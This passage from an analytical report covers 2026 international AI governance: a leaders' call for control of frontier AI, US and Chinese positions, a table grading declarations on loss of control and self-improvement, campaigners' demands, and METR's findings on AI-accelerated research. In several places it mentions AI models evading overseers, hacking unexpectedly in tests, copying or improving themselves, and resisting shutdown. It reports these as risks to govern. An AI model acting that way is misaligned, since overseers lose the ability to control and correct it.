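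The 20 countries do not include France, Britain, the United States or China. Half of them had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Türkiye endorsed neither the Paris summit's statement nor the New Delhi declaration. The other ten had not endorsed a text this explicit before, though four of them (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) belong to the EU, which endorsed Bletchley as a body.

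The call remains open to other leaders. France has since supported it indirectly by signing the Paris declaration. In the introduction to the text that the Élysée published, the signatories credit the call, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but this reference does not commit France to the call's three demands.

### Objections from Berlin and Washington

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the leaders' intention but thought they had misunderstood the problem. He argued that people are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against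 hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement would be faster, and the two approaches are compatible. But laws against hacking usually apply to people who break in deliberately, and a company whose model does so unexpectedly during a test may not have intended it. EU and US enforcement would also have limited reach over developers elsewhere. His distinction between the technology and the companies works for a firm that cuts corners, but not for one that follows every rule and whose model still escapes.

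The United States had the opposite objection, that the call could lead to too much control. President Trump told the General Assembly that week that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports. His adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue about AI must not "drift toward global governance". An institution that verifies what American companies are doing would be global governance, though UN members have so far only heard a proposal to explore it.

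China's position is harder to explain because it has long argued for a central UN role, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China might have objected to outside evaluators examining its models, or to joining a text that other governments had already written. Neither government seems to have given a reason.

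Singapore went further than the text it had signed. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that members should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's approach to climate change.

### What the United States and China put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September, three days after the launch. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving further apart on AI that summer. The written result on AI was a few sentences from each government about a new dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

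ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", while the White House used "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed on the term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

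The new term will confuse anyone who studies principle statements by keyword search. For example, the search for "super intelligence" that Zeng and colleagues ran in 2018 would now pick up an American document about chatbots.

Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reproduces further details from China's Ministry of Commerce. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had already held a first session. This gives it senior leadership, but a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt talks about AI incidents.

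Bessent raised much more serious subjects than the written text does. He suggested that later talks could cover responses to "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" (a paraphrase in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*) and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The text mentions only "risks" and "incidents", so it gets a 1 on all four risks. Even a 1 is generous for this wording, though the grade is a little unfair because a working channel could matter more in an emergency than a well-written declaration.

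In September, Trump told reporters that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it" and that he would rather not cooperate more closely while the United States was so far ahead.

Bessent had changed his tone by 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these guardrails would be or when they would apply.

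Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a further condition from the same interview, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to the same article, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

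If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But there is no agreed text to grade, and the only evidence is what one official said in a television interview. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer presses a button when the computer recommends it, and "major" leaves smaller attacks to the computer.

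| Text | Adopted or endorsed by | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | UN members, without a vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | UN members, without a vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resolution on the panel and dialogue, 2025 | UN members, without a vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
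| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| US–China summit outcomes, September 2026 | United States and China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The call's score of 3 on loss of control is debatable. The leaders never used the phrase or specified what evaluators should test for, so a strict grader could give it a 2. A 3 is defensible because they described AI systems evading the people in charge of them and asked for independent evaluation in response. The call scores 1 on catastrophic risk, which may look harsh given its alarming title, because the leaders wrote only of "serious risks to safety and security". That wording is milder than Bletchley's "catastrophic" and, unlike Seoul's "severe", comes without examples such as biological weapons.

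### What campaigners asked for

Non-governmental groups had already asked for prohibitions. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people would find it increasingly difficult to exert "meaningful human control". It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit everywhere. The leaders' call contains no such prohibitions, so a company could comply with it and build any AI system as long as it tested the system.

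The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence a month later. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. The 2025 statement was a large change from the institute's 2017 Asilomar list, which accepted superintelligence on condition that developers aimed to serve widely shared ideals.

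Both conditions would be difficult to apply. Scientists disagree about whether current methods could ever control a superintelligence, and the statement includes no measure of consensus or public support. It is also unclear when a laboratory has started to develop superintelligence rather than a somewhat better model. The leaders' capability thresholds would raise the same measurement problem, but crossing one would lead to a meeting, so a mistake would have much less serious consequences.

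The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated the demand for a prohibition. It also called for powerful systems to have an off switch, and for developers not to build systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Asilomar's principle 22 had called for strict control of self-improving systems, on the assumption that they would be built.

On 24 September 2026, the day Trump and Xi met, AI Safety Connect published a civil-society statement on limiting recursive self-improvement. The group brings together diplomats and AI safety specialists. The leaders' call for control of frontier AI, issued three days earlier, does not mention recursive self-improvement, and no summit declaration since Bletchley contains a call to limit it.

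The gap is partly due to who has to agree. Campaigners write a text and then look for supporters, so they can include a sentence that most governments would reject. Stubb and Støre needed signatures from leaders with very different interests, some of whom hoped to attract AI companies. Governments also have to consider that opponents at home can ask why they haven't done what they agreed to.

### Why self-improvement had become a present concern

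The best outside evidence on self-improvement came a few weeks after the civil-society statement, when the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

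When AI research moves twice as fast, an improvement that used to take a year takes six months, and people have half as long to notice that something has gone wrong. This speedup is evidence for the first step of recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research faster. It does not establish that each gain produces a larger one, since a single doubling could also be followed by a steady pace. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to automate and score, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.

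Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up too. The redaction is sensible if the evidence is as useful as Anthropic believes, but it means that governments hoping to act on capability thresholds would depend on companies to tell them how quickly a threshold was approaching.

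The leaders' demand for testing before deployment would do little about this, because a model speeds up AI research while its developer is still using it in-house. The developer may have finished much of the work on the next model before any outside evaluator has to see the current one.
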